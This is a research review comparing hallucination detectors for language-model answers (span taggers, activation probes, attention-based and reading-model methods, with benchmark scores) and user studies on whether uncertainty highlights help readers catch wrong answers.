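*keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* describes a method that, like semantic entropy, treats variation between answers as a sign of error. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model answers the same question 20 times, and software marks the parts of the original answer that have few matches among the new answers or whose matches vary a lot.

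On English answers, the method had an overlap of 0.37, barely above the 0.35 from marking every character. On Swedish answers, marking every character did better, with 0.54 against the method's 0.40. The method can also mark true statements that vary between samples. One model named the wrong Games when asked for Cape Verde's first Summer Olympics. The marks covered the error but also some correct words around it.

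### Seven methods on six tasks

*SHAM-Bench*, published in October 2026, tests seven methods on the same 6,461 examples from six human-labelled datasets. The examples cover six tasks: questions with a source, questions without one, descriptions written from data records, biographies, summaries and translations. For the questions and biographies that had no source, the benchmark supplied text retrieved by GPT-5, so every method had something to compare the answer with.

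Two of the methods, MiniCheck and AlignScore, judge whole sentences only. These are the F1 scores of the other five:

| Task | RAGTruth model | GPT-5-mini, prompted | LettuceDetect | FAVA | PsiloQA classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a source | 0.865 | 0.603 | 0.833 | 0.696 | 0.072 |
| Descriptions from data | 0.654 | 0.528 | 0.614 | 0.243 | 0.089 |
| Summaries | 0.469 | 0.495 | 0.541 | 0.376 | 0.359 |
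| Questions without a source | 0.367 | 0.402 | 0.324 | 0.319 | 0.338 |
| Biographies | 0.354 | 0.525 | 0.198 | 0.244 | 0.363 |
| Translations | 0.398 | 0.435 | 0.382 | 0.411 | 0.216 |
| **Average, spans** | 0.518 | 0.498 | 0.482 | 0.381 | 0.239 |
| **Average, sentences** | 0.638 | 0.691 | 0.638 | 0.540 | 0.484 |

The RAGTruth model has the highest average for spans, but the examples for the first two tasks all come from RAGTruth, the dataset on which it and LettuceDetect were trained. On the three tasks with no RAGTruth examples, it averages 0.37, compared with 0.45 for GPT-5-mini. Within the summary task, the RAGTruth model scored 0.835 on RAGTruth's examples but only 0.323 and 0.357 on the two other datasets. GPT-5-mini scored 0.541, 0.387 and 0.514 on the same three sets.

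Part of this drop comes from the scoring. If an answer has no errors and a tagger marks nothing, F1 is undefined, and *SHAM-Bench* appears to count such cases as 1. About 70% of the question answers and summaries in RAGTruth have no marked errors, so a tagger that seldom marks anything scores well on them. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small prompted model that rarely marked any span, scored 0.670 on RAGTruth's questions, above GPT-5-mini. LettuceDetect scored 0.833 on these questions in *SHAM-Bench*, but 0.644 by the measure that Kovács and Recski used. On summaries, it scored 0.695 and 0.446 respectively.

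The fine-tuned taggers have trouble with unfamiliar text, though, because they learn how often to mark as well as what to mark. According to *SHAM-Bench*, 96% of the PsiloQA classifier's training answers contained an error, and the classifier marks too much. On biographies it caught 99% of the false tokens, but only 24% of the tokens it marked were false. The RAGTruth model learned from summaries with few false words and marks too little where errors are common. Developers should therefore fine-tune a tagger on text in which errors are about as frequent as in the text it will check.

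Prompted models scored higher when they could reason before answering. GPT-5-mini's average score rose from 0.425 to 0.498, and the average for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, rose from 0.298 to 0.442. Qwen3-4B improved most on answers without errors, where its score rose from 0.13 to 0.67. Without reasoning, it had been marking correct text in these answers as false. Automatically tuning the prompt with only five examples per task did not improve GPT-5-mini's average, which was 0.497.

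GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and neither this comparison nor the one by Kovács and colleagues includes the strongest general models of late 2026. Newer models may well be better taggers, so these scores are a poor guide to how well prompting can work now.

### Spans and sentences

GPT-5-mini has the highest average score on sentences, at 0.691. MiniCheck and AlignScore score 0.632 and 0.595. All five span taggers score higher on sentences than on spans, because a mark anywhere in the right sentence counts as correct.

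According to the source for one summary in the benchmark, about 55% of undergraduates at the University of Mississippi, and 60% of its students overall, come from Mississippi. The summary describes "a student body that is 55% undergraduate and 60% overall from Mississippi". GPT-5-mini marked every token that the annotators had marked, but two-thirds of the tokens it marked were ones they had left unmarked. Its F1 for this summary was 0.5 for spans and 1 for sentences. The extra highlighting would matter little to an overseer who was going to check the whole sentence anyway.

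A tagger can also mark too much and still score well on sentences. The PsiloQA classifier's score on biographies rises from 0.363 for spans to 0.754 for sentences, second only to GPT-5-mini among the span taggers. It marked almost everything, and about two-thirds of the sentences it marked contained an error. A reader would still have to check nearly the whole biography.

### What the prompted tagger missed

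GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped with 7,542 (74.9%) of the 10,066 spans the annotators marked. This is a lenient test, since one shared word counts as an overlap and a tagger that marked every word would score 100%. Many of the overlapping marks matched only roughly. GPT-5-mini's marks were 23 words longer on average where it marked more than the annotators did, and 31 words shorter where it marked less.

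GPT-5.4, a newer model, then sorted the 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini had missed completely. It classified 64% as labelling errors, such as marks on stray fragments or on text that the source supports. It classified another 14% as overgeneralisations, 11% as unsupported details (such as calling a restaurant "casual" when its record left the atmosphere blank), 7% as misattributed content and 3% as subjective language.

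If these judgements are right, about 1,600 of the annotators' marks were mistakes, and GPT-5-mini completely missed only about 900 real errors. But no expert checked the judgements, and GPT-5.4 may overlook the same subtle errors as GPT-5-mini because both come from the same developer. The analysis also covers only the spans GPT-5-mini missed. Some of the 7,542 spans it found may be labelling errors too, and these still count in its favour.

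### Errors in mathematical reasoning

A solution to a maths problem usually comes with no source document, and its errors may be wrong calculations or invalid steps. Min and colleagues built TokenHD, a tagger for such errors that reads only the problem and the solution. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training solutions, and four "critic" models (o4-mini, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model) marked the errors in them. Each critic checked a solution several times because its marks could change between attempts.

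The training label for token i is a weighted average of the critics' marks:

a_i = Σ_k w_k × a_(i,k)

Here a_(i,k) is the share of critic k's attempts that marked the token, and w_k is the critic's weight. The weights add up to 1. Min and colleagues chose the weights that minimized the squared error between the labels and reference labels on a small set of solutions. The weights were about 0.60 for o4-mini, 0.30 for GPT-4.1, 0.09 for QwQ-32B and close to zero for the DeepSeek model.

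Suppose a solution contains "7 × 8 = 54", and o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mark "54" on every attempt while the other two critics never do. The weighted label is 0.90, compared with a plain average of 0.50. If o4-mini never marks "54" but the other three always do, the weighted label is 0.40, compared with a plain average of 0.75. The labels therefore depend mainly on o4-mini, but the other critics still affect what the tagger learns because it trains on the exact values rather than a yes-or-no cut-off. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter tagger, the weighted labels gave better results than o4-mini's marks alone.

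The taggers are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on about 49,000 solutions to give each token a score. Most tokens are correct, so a tagger could get a low loss by giving every token a low score. To prevent this, the loss gives the rarer class more weight. If 5% of the tokens in a solution are errors, the term for errors has a weight of 0.95 and the term for correct tokens has a weight of 0.05.

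These are the token F1 scores on four sets of maths problems:

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenHD, 0.6B | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| TokenHD, 8B | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini, prompted | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Even the smallest TokenHD model, with 0.6B parameters, beats QwQ-32B, which is about 50 times larger and writes out its reasoning first, but no TokenHD model matches o4-mini. However, these scores cover only solutions that contain errors. On fully correct solutions, the 0.6B model wrongly marked 5% to 11% of tokens, the 8B model 1% to 4%, and QwQ-32B less than 1%. The smallest model would therefore produce many more false alarms when most solutions are correct.

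The reference labels came from two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o3, so the F1 scores measure agreement with those models and not with mathematicians. This may favour o4-mini, which is also from OpenAI. It may also favour TokenHD, because Min and colleagues chose the critics' weights to match reference labels. Human raters gave the reference marks for maths and science 4.63 out of 5, but they were rating existing marks with help from Gemini-3.1-Pro, which is easier than marking the solutions themselves.

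TokenHD transferred well to science and finance questions, where the 8B model scored between 0.64 and 0.66, but it did worse on text from some other models. Its score fell from 0.65 to 0.41 on MATH-500 solutions by Gemini-2.0-Flash, and was below 0.30 on Gemini's code. Adding code and Gemini's maths solutions to the training data raised the code scores to 0.68 and 0.57, but raised the score on Gemini's maths only to 0.42.

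Min and colleagues also tested whether the marks help a model correct itself. GPT-4o-mini had up to three attempts to fix each of its wrong solutions to MATH-500 problems. It fixed 16.9% when told only that the solution was wrong, 19.9% with TokenHD's marks and 20.3% with the reference marks. Better marks could therefore add little here, since GPT-4o-mini failed to fix about 80% of the solutions even with the reference marks.

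## Which points to errors better, a probe or a span tagger?

Which detector is better depends on the setting. When an answer should match a supplied source and there are plenty of labelled examples, a fine-tuned span tagger usually marks errors at least as well as a probe. A probe has the advantage when there is no source, or when software has to react while the model is still writing. The evidence comes from a few studies that ran both on the same text.

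### Why scores from separate studies don't settle it

Probe and tagger scores aren't directly comparable, because the two were tested on different tasks. The best probe from Obeso and colleagues had an AUC of 0.90 on long answers, but it only had to rank entities that the labelling model had picked out. The best tagger in *SHAM-Bench*, which had an average F1 of 0.52, had to find the false words in running text, and every ordinary word it marked by mistake lowered its score.

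AUC and F1 can also give opposite impressions of the same detector. Lookback Lens measures how much a model draws on the source, rather than its own earlier output, when it writes each token. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.85 for it on tokens from RAGTruth's question-answering part. *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.13 on the same part. The two papers tested it on different language models, but the main reason for the gap is probably that only about 5% of the tokens are false. A detector can rank most false tokens above most true ones and still score few of them above its threshold. In Ogasa and Arase's test, Lookback Lens marked only 8% of the false tokens.

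The labels differ too. Obeso and colleagues' labels measure factuality, while RAGTruth's measure faithfulness to a supplied text.

*SHAM-Bench* would be a natural place for a direct comparison, but it leaves out detectors that need access to a model's internals.

### Probes and taggers on the same text

The cleanest comparison comes from Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIN*, a software toolkit for hallucination detection. They built a probe and a tagger from the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B. The probe used the activations of the unmodified model as it processed a source, a question and an answer. For the tagger, they fine-tuned the model to put tags around the unsupported spans. These are the results on English answers from PsiloQA, the dataset that GPT-4o labelled:

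| Detector | AUC | Character F1 | Character overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen3-4B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuned ModernBERT | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Prompted GPT-5.4-mini | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Prompted Qwen3-4B | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The probe and the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B tagger rank characters equally well, but the tagger's marks match the reference more closely. Part of that advantage may come from the tagger learning where GPT-4o tends to start and end marks.

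The F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because marking every character as false would give an F1 of about 0.68. This estimate comes from the study's figures for average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall. A detector that gives every character the same score gets an average precision equal to the share of false characters. The prompted Qwen3-4B found almost nothing and got 0.51, so about half the characters must be false.

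Parchiev and colleagues found a larger gap when the detectors classified whole answers. On the three parts of RAGTruth, the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94, and the best probe for each part had 0.83 to 0.88. The probes did better than two smaller fine-tuned classifiers. In another test, Qwen3-4B had written the answers, so the probe could use activations from the model that wrote them. The fine-tuned model still had the higher AUC, at 0.87 against 0.78.

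Ridder and colleagues compared detectors on three sets of questions with sources. One of the probes was the LoRA probe that Obeso and colleagues trained for Llama-3.1-8B. These are the AUCs for individual tokens, with an asterisk where the detector had trained on data from the same set:

| Detector | Kind | RAGTruth questions | RAGognize | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | Tagger | 0.96* | 0.61 | 0.69 |
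| HDM-2 | Tagger | 0.91* | 0.69 | 0.75* |
| Obeso and colleagues' probe | Probe | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| RAGognizer | Probe trained with its model | 0.90 | 0.93* | 0.77 |

In this comparison, training data matters more than the type of detector. LettuceDetect is the best of the four on RAGTruth, which it was trained on, and the worst on the other two datasets. The probe from Obeso and colleagues was trained on labels for whether a claim is true, rather than whether a source supports it, which probably explains its modest scores. RAGognizer, built by the researchers who ran the comparison, transfers best to data it wasn't trained on.

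RAGognizer also shows how similar probes and span taggers can be. It places a small neural network on a middle layer of a language model and trains the network and the model's adapters together, so that the model can still write answers. When Ridder and colleagues dropped the writing ability and moved the network to the last layer, the AUC rose only from 0.927 to 0.937. This version is much like LettuceDetect, which is also a classifier on a language model's activations. The practical difference between probes and span taggers is whether the underlying model must also write answers.

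Obeso and colleagues also compared their LoRA probes with asking the model about its own sentences. They kept only sentences whose labelled entities were all supported or all hallucinated, and used equal numbers of each. The probes did much better on long answers, but on short trivia answers asking the model gave AUCs of 0.81 to 0.89. The model had to answer yes or no without searching, so these results are weak evidence of how a probe would compare with a strong tagger.

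*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes an even smaller test, which used one answer about the film *Her*. Three of the answer's 14 details were wrong. A model trained to answer questions about activations flagged three statements, two of which were errors. Asking the original model follow-up questions about its statements worked about as well.

### Attention-based span detection

Ogasa and Arase's detector uses only a model's attention weights. For every token in an answer, it calculates the average attention the token receives from later tokens, how evenly that attention is spread, and how evenly the token's own attention is spread over earlier text. The idea is that these patterns become irregular when a model makes something up. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 32 sets of attention weights each, so the three measures give 3,072 numbers per token.

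A small classifier turns these numbers into labels. Its last step chooses the labels for the whole answer together, which favours continuous spans over scattered tokens. This suits human marks, which usually cover several tokens in a row. According to *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), the median false span in RAGTruth is 5 tokens long, and only 10.5% of spans are a single token. A token is false 90% of the time when the one before it is false, but only 0.6% of the time when the one before it is true.

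Ogasa and Arase compared their detector with a tagger made by fine-tuning the same language model to output the positions of false spans. These are the token F1 scores on RAGTruth:

| Detector | Questions | Descriptions from data | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Attention, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
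| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The tagger is better on questions. The attention detector is clearly better only on descriptions with Llama, and the other differences are too small to mean much. In one example, a news article says US national parks will be free on a Saturday and Sunday during a week of events from April 18 to 26. The summary gives the free days as "on April 18-19 and 25-26". The attention detector marked everything in that phrase except "on", while the fine-tuned model marked nothing.

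Both methods had trouble with contradictions. On questions, the attention detector with Llama found 74% of the tokens in obvious unsupported additions but only 4% of those in obvious contradictions. The fine-tuned model found 64% and 8%. The gap was smaller on summaries. On descriptions, however, the attention detector found 65% of the contradicting tokens and the fine-tuned model 44%. Contradictions may be hard to detect because they stay close to the source, as when an answer draws on the right sentence but changes 1867 to 1876.

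### A probe on a second model

Outsiders can probe a closed model's answers by running the question, any source and the finished answer through a second, open model in a single pass. Parchiev and colleagues' probes worked this way on RAGTruth and PsiloQA, and so did Ogasa and Arase's attention detector.

This arrangement allows a comparison that is impractical while a model is writing. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, run the open model on the same answer twice, once with the retrieved documents and once without, and subtract the activations:

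Δh_i = h_i(with documents) − h_i(without documents)

If a document gives Curie's birth year as 1867, adding it should change the activations at "1867" in a consistent way. At an unsupported detail the change should be weaker or less coherent. But a token can also draw on the documents indirectly, through earlier words of the answer, so the method calculates a second quantity:

c_i = Δh_i − Σ_(j<i) α_ij × Δh_j

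Here α_ij is the attention weight from token i to an earlier answer token j. The sum estimates the documents' influence on token i through earlier answer tokens, and c_i is the remaining influence. A small neural network uses Δh_i and c_i to score each token, and a final step smooths the scores so that neighbouring tokens tend to get similar ones.

With Qwen3-8B as the reader, average precision on RAGTruth questions was 0.47 using Δh alone, 0.53 after adding c, and 0.59 after smoothing. An ordinary probe on the same model reached 0.42. The gap in AUC was smaller, at 0.94 for the full method and 0.88 for the ordinary probe. Furumai and colleagues did not compare CORTEX with any text-only taggers, so it is unclear whether it would beat a good one. CORTEX also counts anything missing from the documents as an error, even if it is true.

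The second model may locate errors better than the writer's own activations do. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained detectors to find the first token of each false span. In answers by SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, only 2.4% of tokens start an error. A detector on SmolLM2's own activations had an AUC of 0.90 but a precision-recall score (similar to average precision) of only 0.36. When Gemma 2, a slightly larger model, read the answers instead, the precision-recall score rose to 0.47.

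Gemma 2 is also more capable than SmolLM2, which could explain the gain. Gupta and Buscaldi therefore had SmolLM2 read answers by Mistral-7B. The best score was 0.24 with SmolLM2's activations, compared with 0.22 with Mistral's own, but two of the five classifiers did better with Mistral's. The test contained only 57 error starts and was run once. It supports the claim that a probe can work without activations from the model that wrote the answer, but not that another model's activations are generally better.

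### When there is no source

Ridder and colleagues also tested detectors on whole answers to questions about well-known subjects. When a source agreed with what models had probably learned in training, LettuceDetect and the probe from Obeso and colleagues both had an AUC of 0.97. When the source contradicted that knowledge, LettuceDetect's AUC fell to 0.94 and the probe's to 0.85. Without a source, the probe scored 0.72, the best of any detector tested, and LettuceDetect scored 0.31, which is worse than guessing.

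LettuceDetect depends on a source, so it would be fairer to compare the probe with a tagger that can search for evidence. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison on biographies. In a human evaluation, its method, based on the writing model's uncertainty, was competitive with a fact-checking tool that used external knowledge. But the method was not a trained probe, and both language models and search tools have improved a great deal since.

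None of these studies tests both a probe and a strong tagger with web search on the same long, free-form answers and scores both against the same human marks. That comparison would matter most for overseeing current models.

### Speed, cost and typical misses

A probe is fast once the activations are available. *MCAIR* (2026) reports that scoring with a probe takes 0.12 to 0.18 milliseconds, compared with 1 to 3 seconds for a call to a language model judge. The more elaborate probe in *SpanUQ* takes less than 50 milliseconds, which adds under 3% to the time needed to write an answer. Generating its training data took about 40 hours of GPU time for each language model, and training took another 3 to 9 hours.

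However, probing can require a lot of processing. In *HalluSAE* (2026), reading all 42 layers of a model took 7.2 times as much processing as running the model without detection, while sampling five answers and comparing them took five times as much. Some taggers are also fast. LettuceDetect processes 30 to 60 answers per second, or one every 17 to 33 milliseconds, roughly.

A probe can also give a warning earlier than any tagger. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found a usable signal before the model had written its first word. For all the models it tested above 410 million parameters, simple measures of output confidence had a higher AUC than probes, so the paper argues that a probe's real advantage is timing. On long answers, however, Obeso and colleagues found that probes were more accurate than measures of output confidence.

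| | Probe on the writing model | Probe on a second model | Span tagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to activations | The writer's | An open reading model's | None from the writer |
| Access to evidence | Only what the writer was given | Documents can be added before reading | Documents or search results, if the tagger accepts them |
| Speed during generation | Scores each token as it appears and can stop the answer | Normally runs on the finished answer | Runs on the finished answer, in milliseconds or seconds |
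| Cost | Very low if it reads one layer | One or two extra passes through the second model | Low for a small classifier, high for a large model with search |
| Natural unit | Token, grouped into entities | Token, often smoothed into spans | Phrase |
| Typical misses | Errors the writer learned as fact | Errors the reading model learned as fact | Errors the evidence doesn't cover, and subtle overstatements |

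### What a reader would see

Suppose an answer contains 100 entities, of which 10 are false, and a detector has 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate, which is close to the best result from Obeso and colleagues. The detector marks 7 of the false entities and misses 3. It also marks 9 of the 90 true entities, so 7 of the 16 marks the reader sees (44%) are right.

If a better model wrote the answer and only 3 entities were false, the same detector would produce about 2 correct marks, 10 false alarms and 1 miss. Only 18% of the marks would be right, although the detector's recall, false positive rate and AUC would not have changed.

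A stricter threshold removes false alarms but misses more errors. If the scores of true and false entities follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with 70% recall at a 10% false positive rate would have about 40% recall at 2%. These are the average results per 100 entities:

| False entities | Threshold | Correct marks | False alarms | Misses | Marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
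| 10 | Looser (70% recall, 10% false positives) | 7 | 9 | 3 | 44% |
| 10 | Stricter (40% recall, 2% false positives) | 4 | 1.8 | 6 | 69% |
| 3 | Looser | 2.1 | 9.7 | 0.9 | 18% |
| 3 | Stricter | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 38% |

A mark multiplies the odds that an entity is false by the recall divided by the false positive rate, which here is 0.7 / 0.1 = 7. If 10 of 100 entities are false, the odds rise from 10:90 to 70:90, so about 44% of marks are correct. If only 3 are false, the odds rise from 3:97 to 21:97, so about 18% are correct. The stricter threshold multiplies the odds by 20.

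At two minutes per check, a reader using the looser threshold spends about 5 minutes for each error found when 10 entities are false, and about 11 minutes when 3 are. This is still much faster than checking entities at random, which would take 20 minutes per error in the first case and 67 in the second. But in the second case, most of the entities the reader checks turn out to be true.

These figures leave out any false alarms on ordinary words.

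### Why better models make precise marking harder

The two cases are realistic, since OpenAI's 2025 figures for incorrect claims in ChatGPT answers were about 10% for one model and under 5% for another. Error rates vary even more across detector benchmarks. In *SHAM-Bench*, the average share of false words in an answer ranges from 3% in RAGTruth's summaries to 47% in an older set of summaries, so a detector that is precise on one dataset may produce mostly false alarms on another.

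Ogasa and Arase found that, within RAGTruth, both kinds of detector did worse on texts with a smaller share of false tokens. On questions, their attention detector with Llama had an F1 of 0.28 for texts with up to 2% false tokens and 0.59 for texts with 6% to 8%. The fine-tuned tagger's F1 rose from 0.38 to 0.62 across the same two groups.

If a detector catches 70% of false entities and at least half of its marks must be correct, it can wrongly mark at most 7.8% of true entities when 10% of all entities are false, 2.2% when 3% are false, and 0.7% when 1% are false. So as models make fewer mistakes, detectors must improve just to keep the same precision.

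The remaining errors may also be harder to find. As a model improves, it probably stops making the easy mistakes first, so the rest are more likely to be ones that a probe's reading model shares or that a quick search doesn't resolve. This fits the cross-model tests by Obeso and colleagues, in which probes were less accurate on text from larger models.

A developer who replaces the writing model should measure precision again on the new model's answers and then choose the threshold again. The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed error would do. In a legal brief, where one invented citation could do serious harm, ten more false alarms may be acceptable if the tool also finds two more errors. For a casual question, that many false alarms would probably lead the reader to ignore the marks.

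## Do highlights help readers catch a model's false answers?

Highlights can stop readers from being misled, but the clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which the highlights usually fell on the errors. In other experiments, readers with highlights were no more accurate than readers without them, or accepted more wrong answers. The highlights came from the probabilities a language model gave its own words, from markup the model added to its answer, or from the researchers. None came from a probe or span tagger trained to detect falsehoods. The experiments tested ordinary readers, whose task differs from that of translators and programmers correcting a draft.

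### Better judgement or more suspicion

If readers with highlights reject more wrong answers, the highlights may have helped them tell right from wrong, made them more suspicious of every answer, or both. A reader could catch every error by rejecting every answer, including the correct ones.

To separate the two effects, researchers need both the share of wrong answers that readers reject (hits) and the share of right answers that they reject (false alarms). Psychologists often combine the two in a measure called d′, or "d prime":

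d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate. z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is 0.52 and z(0.2) is −0.84. The formula assumes that every answer arouses some suspicion, and that the levels of suspicion for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, with the curve for wrong answers further to the right. The reader rejects any answer whose suspicion level is above a threshold. A reader who becomes warier of all answers has a lower threshold, which raises both H and F but does not change d′, the distance between the two curves.

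Suppose four groups of readers each judge 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones:

| Readers | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 50 | 20 | 0.84 |
| Highlights that improve judgement | 70 | 20 | 1.37 |
| Highlights that only raise suspicion | 70 | 38 | 0.83 |
| Highlights that only reassure | 30 | 9 | 0.82 |

Counting only caught errors would make the second and third kinds of highlight look equally good. The difference between them matters most when errors are rare. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, readers with either kind would catch 20 more errors than readers without highlights, but readers with the third kind would also reject 162 more right answers. The third kind could still be worthwhile if rejecting an answer only means looking it up and a missed error would do serious harm.

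### When the highlights coincide with the errors

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) asked people to choose vehicles for a delivery business. In the second experiment, 120 online workers compared three pairs of SUVs. They used a search tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to find which SUV in each pair had more cargo space relative to its length.

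The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups, which would be about 40 people each if the split was even. One group saw plain text. Another saw each measurement in green if GPT-3 had given it a probability above 50%, and in red otherwise. The third saw only the red highlights. The tool coloured only measurements and based the colour on a single token, such as "47" in "47.2".

For the first two pairs, the researchers gave the tool the true measurements, so its answers were mostly right and its confidence was high. For the third pair, they withheld the measurements on a person's first query. The tool then often reported the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made a large vehicle seem to have very little room. GPT-3 tended to assign these wrong figures a low probability, so they appeared in red.

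On the first two pairs, accuracy was high and similar in all groups. On the third pair, 26% of people without highlights chose the right vehicle, compared with 58% of those who saw red and green highlights and 53% of those who saw only red. The highlights prevented much of the harm, but random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. In the researchers' first experiment, 93% of people with an ordinary search engine chose correctly on a similarly difficult pair. That experiment used a newer model for its AI tool, so the results are not directly comparable.

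The improvement came mainly from people checking the tool's answers. On the third pair, people averaged 2.2 queries without highlights, 3.0 with red alone and 3.6 with both colours. Spatharioti and colleagues also looked at people whose first query asked for the whole comparison at once. With highlights, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question on the second pair, where the tool was right, and 15 of 31 did so on the third, where it was usually wrong. Without highlights, only 2 of 19 followed up on either pair, although all 19 had received a wrong answer on the third.

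These results suggest that the highlights improved readers' judgement rather than making them more suspicious in general, because readers did most of their extra checking where it was needed. But about half of the people with highlights still did not follow up on the third pair. The conditions were also unusually good, since the tool usually marked wrong figures in red and seldom marked right ones, and a second query gave access to the true measurements. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how readers would respond to false alarms or unmarked errors.

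### Words, reasoning steps or whole answers

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested displays under harder conditions. They gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine, each with an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants had degrees but didn't work in medicine, and they could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

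There were four groups of 48 readers. The first saw no information about uncertainty. The second saw each word highlighted in red, with a darker shade for words the model had given a lower probability, and could use a slider to hide the fainter highlights. The third saw a diagram that broke the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a percentage. The fourth saw one percentage for the whole answer. The percentages in the last two displays came from asking the model how uncertain it was.

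Here a rejection means that the participant's final answer differed from the model's. The d′ values are calculated from each group's overall percentages:

| Display | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 52.8% | 18.0% | 0.99 |
| Words | 41.7% | 11.9% | 0.97 |
| Reasoning steps | 49.4% | 18.4% | 0.89 |
| Whole answer | 43.7% | 23.2% | 0.57 |

Highlighting words made people trust the model more but didn't make them better at judging its answers. They agreed with the model 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% in the group without uncertainty information, a statistically significant difference. Agreement rose for right and wrong answers alike, so d′, which measures how well people told the two apart, hardly changed.

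No display reliably improved accuracy. Estimated accuracy was 65.7% without uncertainty information, 64.8% with highlighted words, 64.6% with reasoning steps and 61.7% with a score for the whole answer. The differences were not statistically significant, so the low d′ for whole-answer scores may be due to chance.

The word highlights were a weak guide to which words were false. When the model had split a word into several tokens, Villavicencio and colleagues scored the word by subtracting the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities from 1. If a model wrote "1876" as "18" with probability 0.9 and "76" with probability 0.4, the score would be 1 − √(0.9 × 0.4), or 40%. Obeso and colleagues found that measures based on token probabilities were much worse than probes at picking out false entities in long answers, so highlights from a better detector might affect readers differently.

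The extra trust may arise because most words in a fluent answer have a high probability. If a wrong answer contains only a few red words, readers may take the rest as confirmed. Some participants said the highlights drew attention to what needed checking, while others called them "visual noise".

Seeing a diagram of the model's reasoning steps made people check its answers less. Participants who saw it clicked a link on about 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group without uncertainty information. Both groups agreed with the model about equally often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram in place of outside checks. This would be a problem for oversight if the model's own confidence percentages were too high, as they often are for wrong answers.

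The experiment cannot show that granularity alone caused these differences. The word display used probabilities and coloured text, the step display used the model's stated uncertainty and a diagram, and the whole-answer display used a bar. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level needs its own method and design in practice. To isolate granularity, researchers could show the same scores as coloured words to one group and as coloured sentences to another.

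Several differences may explain why highlights helped people choose an SUV but not answer medical questions. In the SUV experiment, the researchers chose a case in which errors and low probabilities tended to occur together, while Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers for the quality of their uncertainty scores. The SUV tool coloured only a few measurements, whereas the medical display could colour any word. The medical questions were also harder to check. One participant reported carefully verifying answers by web search and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right, no better than guessing.

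### Trusting wrong answers less, and right ones too

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment as evidence that highlighting uncertain text reduces over-reliance but also leads people to reject correct answers. That experiment, reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), had 400 participants. They answered two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars from photographs. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which could be good or bad, and answered again.

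Reliance on a model is easier to measure when people answer once before seeing its advice and again afterwards. If someone's first answer conflicts with the advice, good judgement means switching when the advice is better and keeping the first answer when it is worse. If an experiment shows the question and the advice together, a person who agrees with the model may have reached the same answer alone.

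Bo and colleagues gave four groups of people advice from a language model. The first group saw plain advice, the second saw advice with the uncertain tokens highlighted, the third saw advice with a disclaimer encouraging them to verify it, and the fourth saw advice that implied an answer without stating it. The study found that the three changes could significantly reduce over-reliance, but generally by making people rely less on good advice as well.

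This trade-off applies to the measures in general, and highlighting affected reliance the least of the three. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against highlights than the citation suggests. It does not support using them either, since highlighting did not improve appropriate reliance and worsened people's impressions.

The tasks may not have suited highlighting. An error in logical reasoning often lies in the step from one statement to the next, so no particular word is false. Bo and colleagues also point out that readers have to understand that the highlights show uncertainty about tokens, not meaning. A word could be highlighted just because the model had several ways to phrase the same conclusion.

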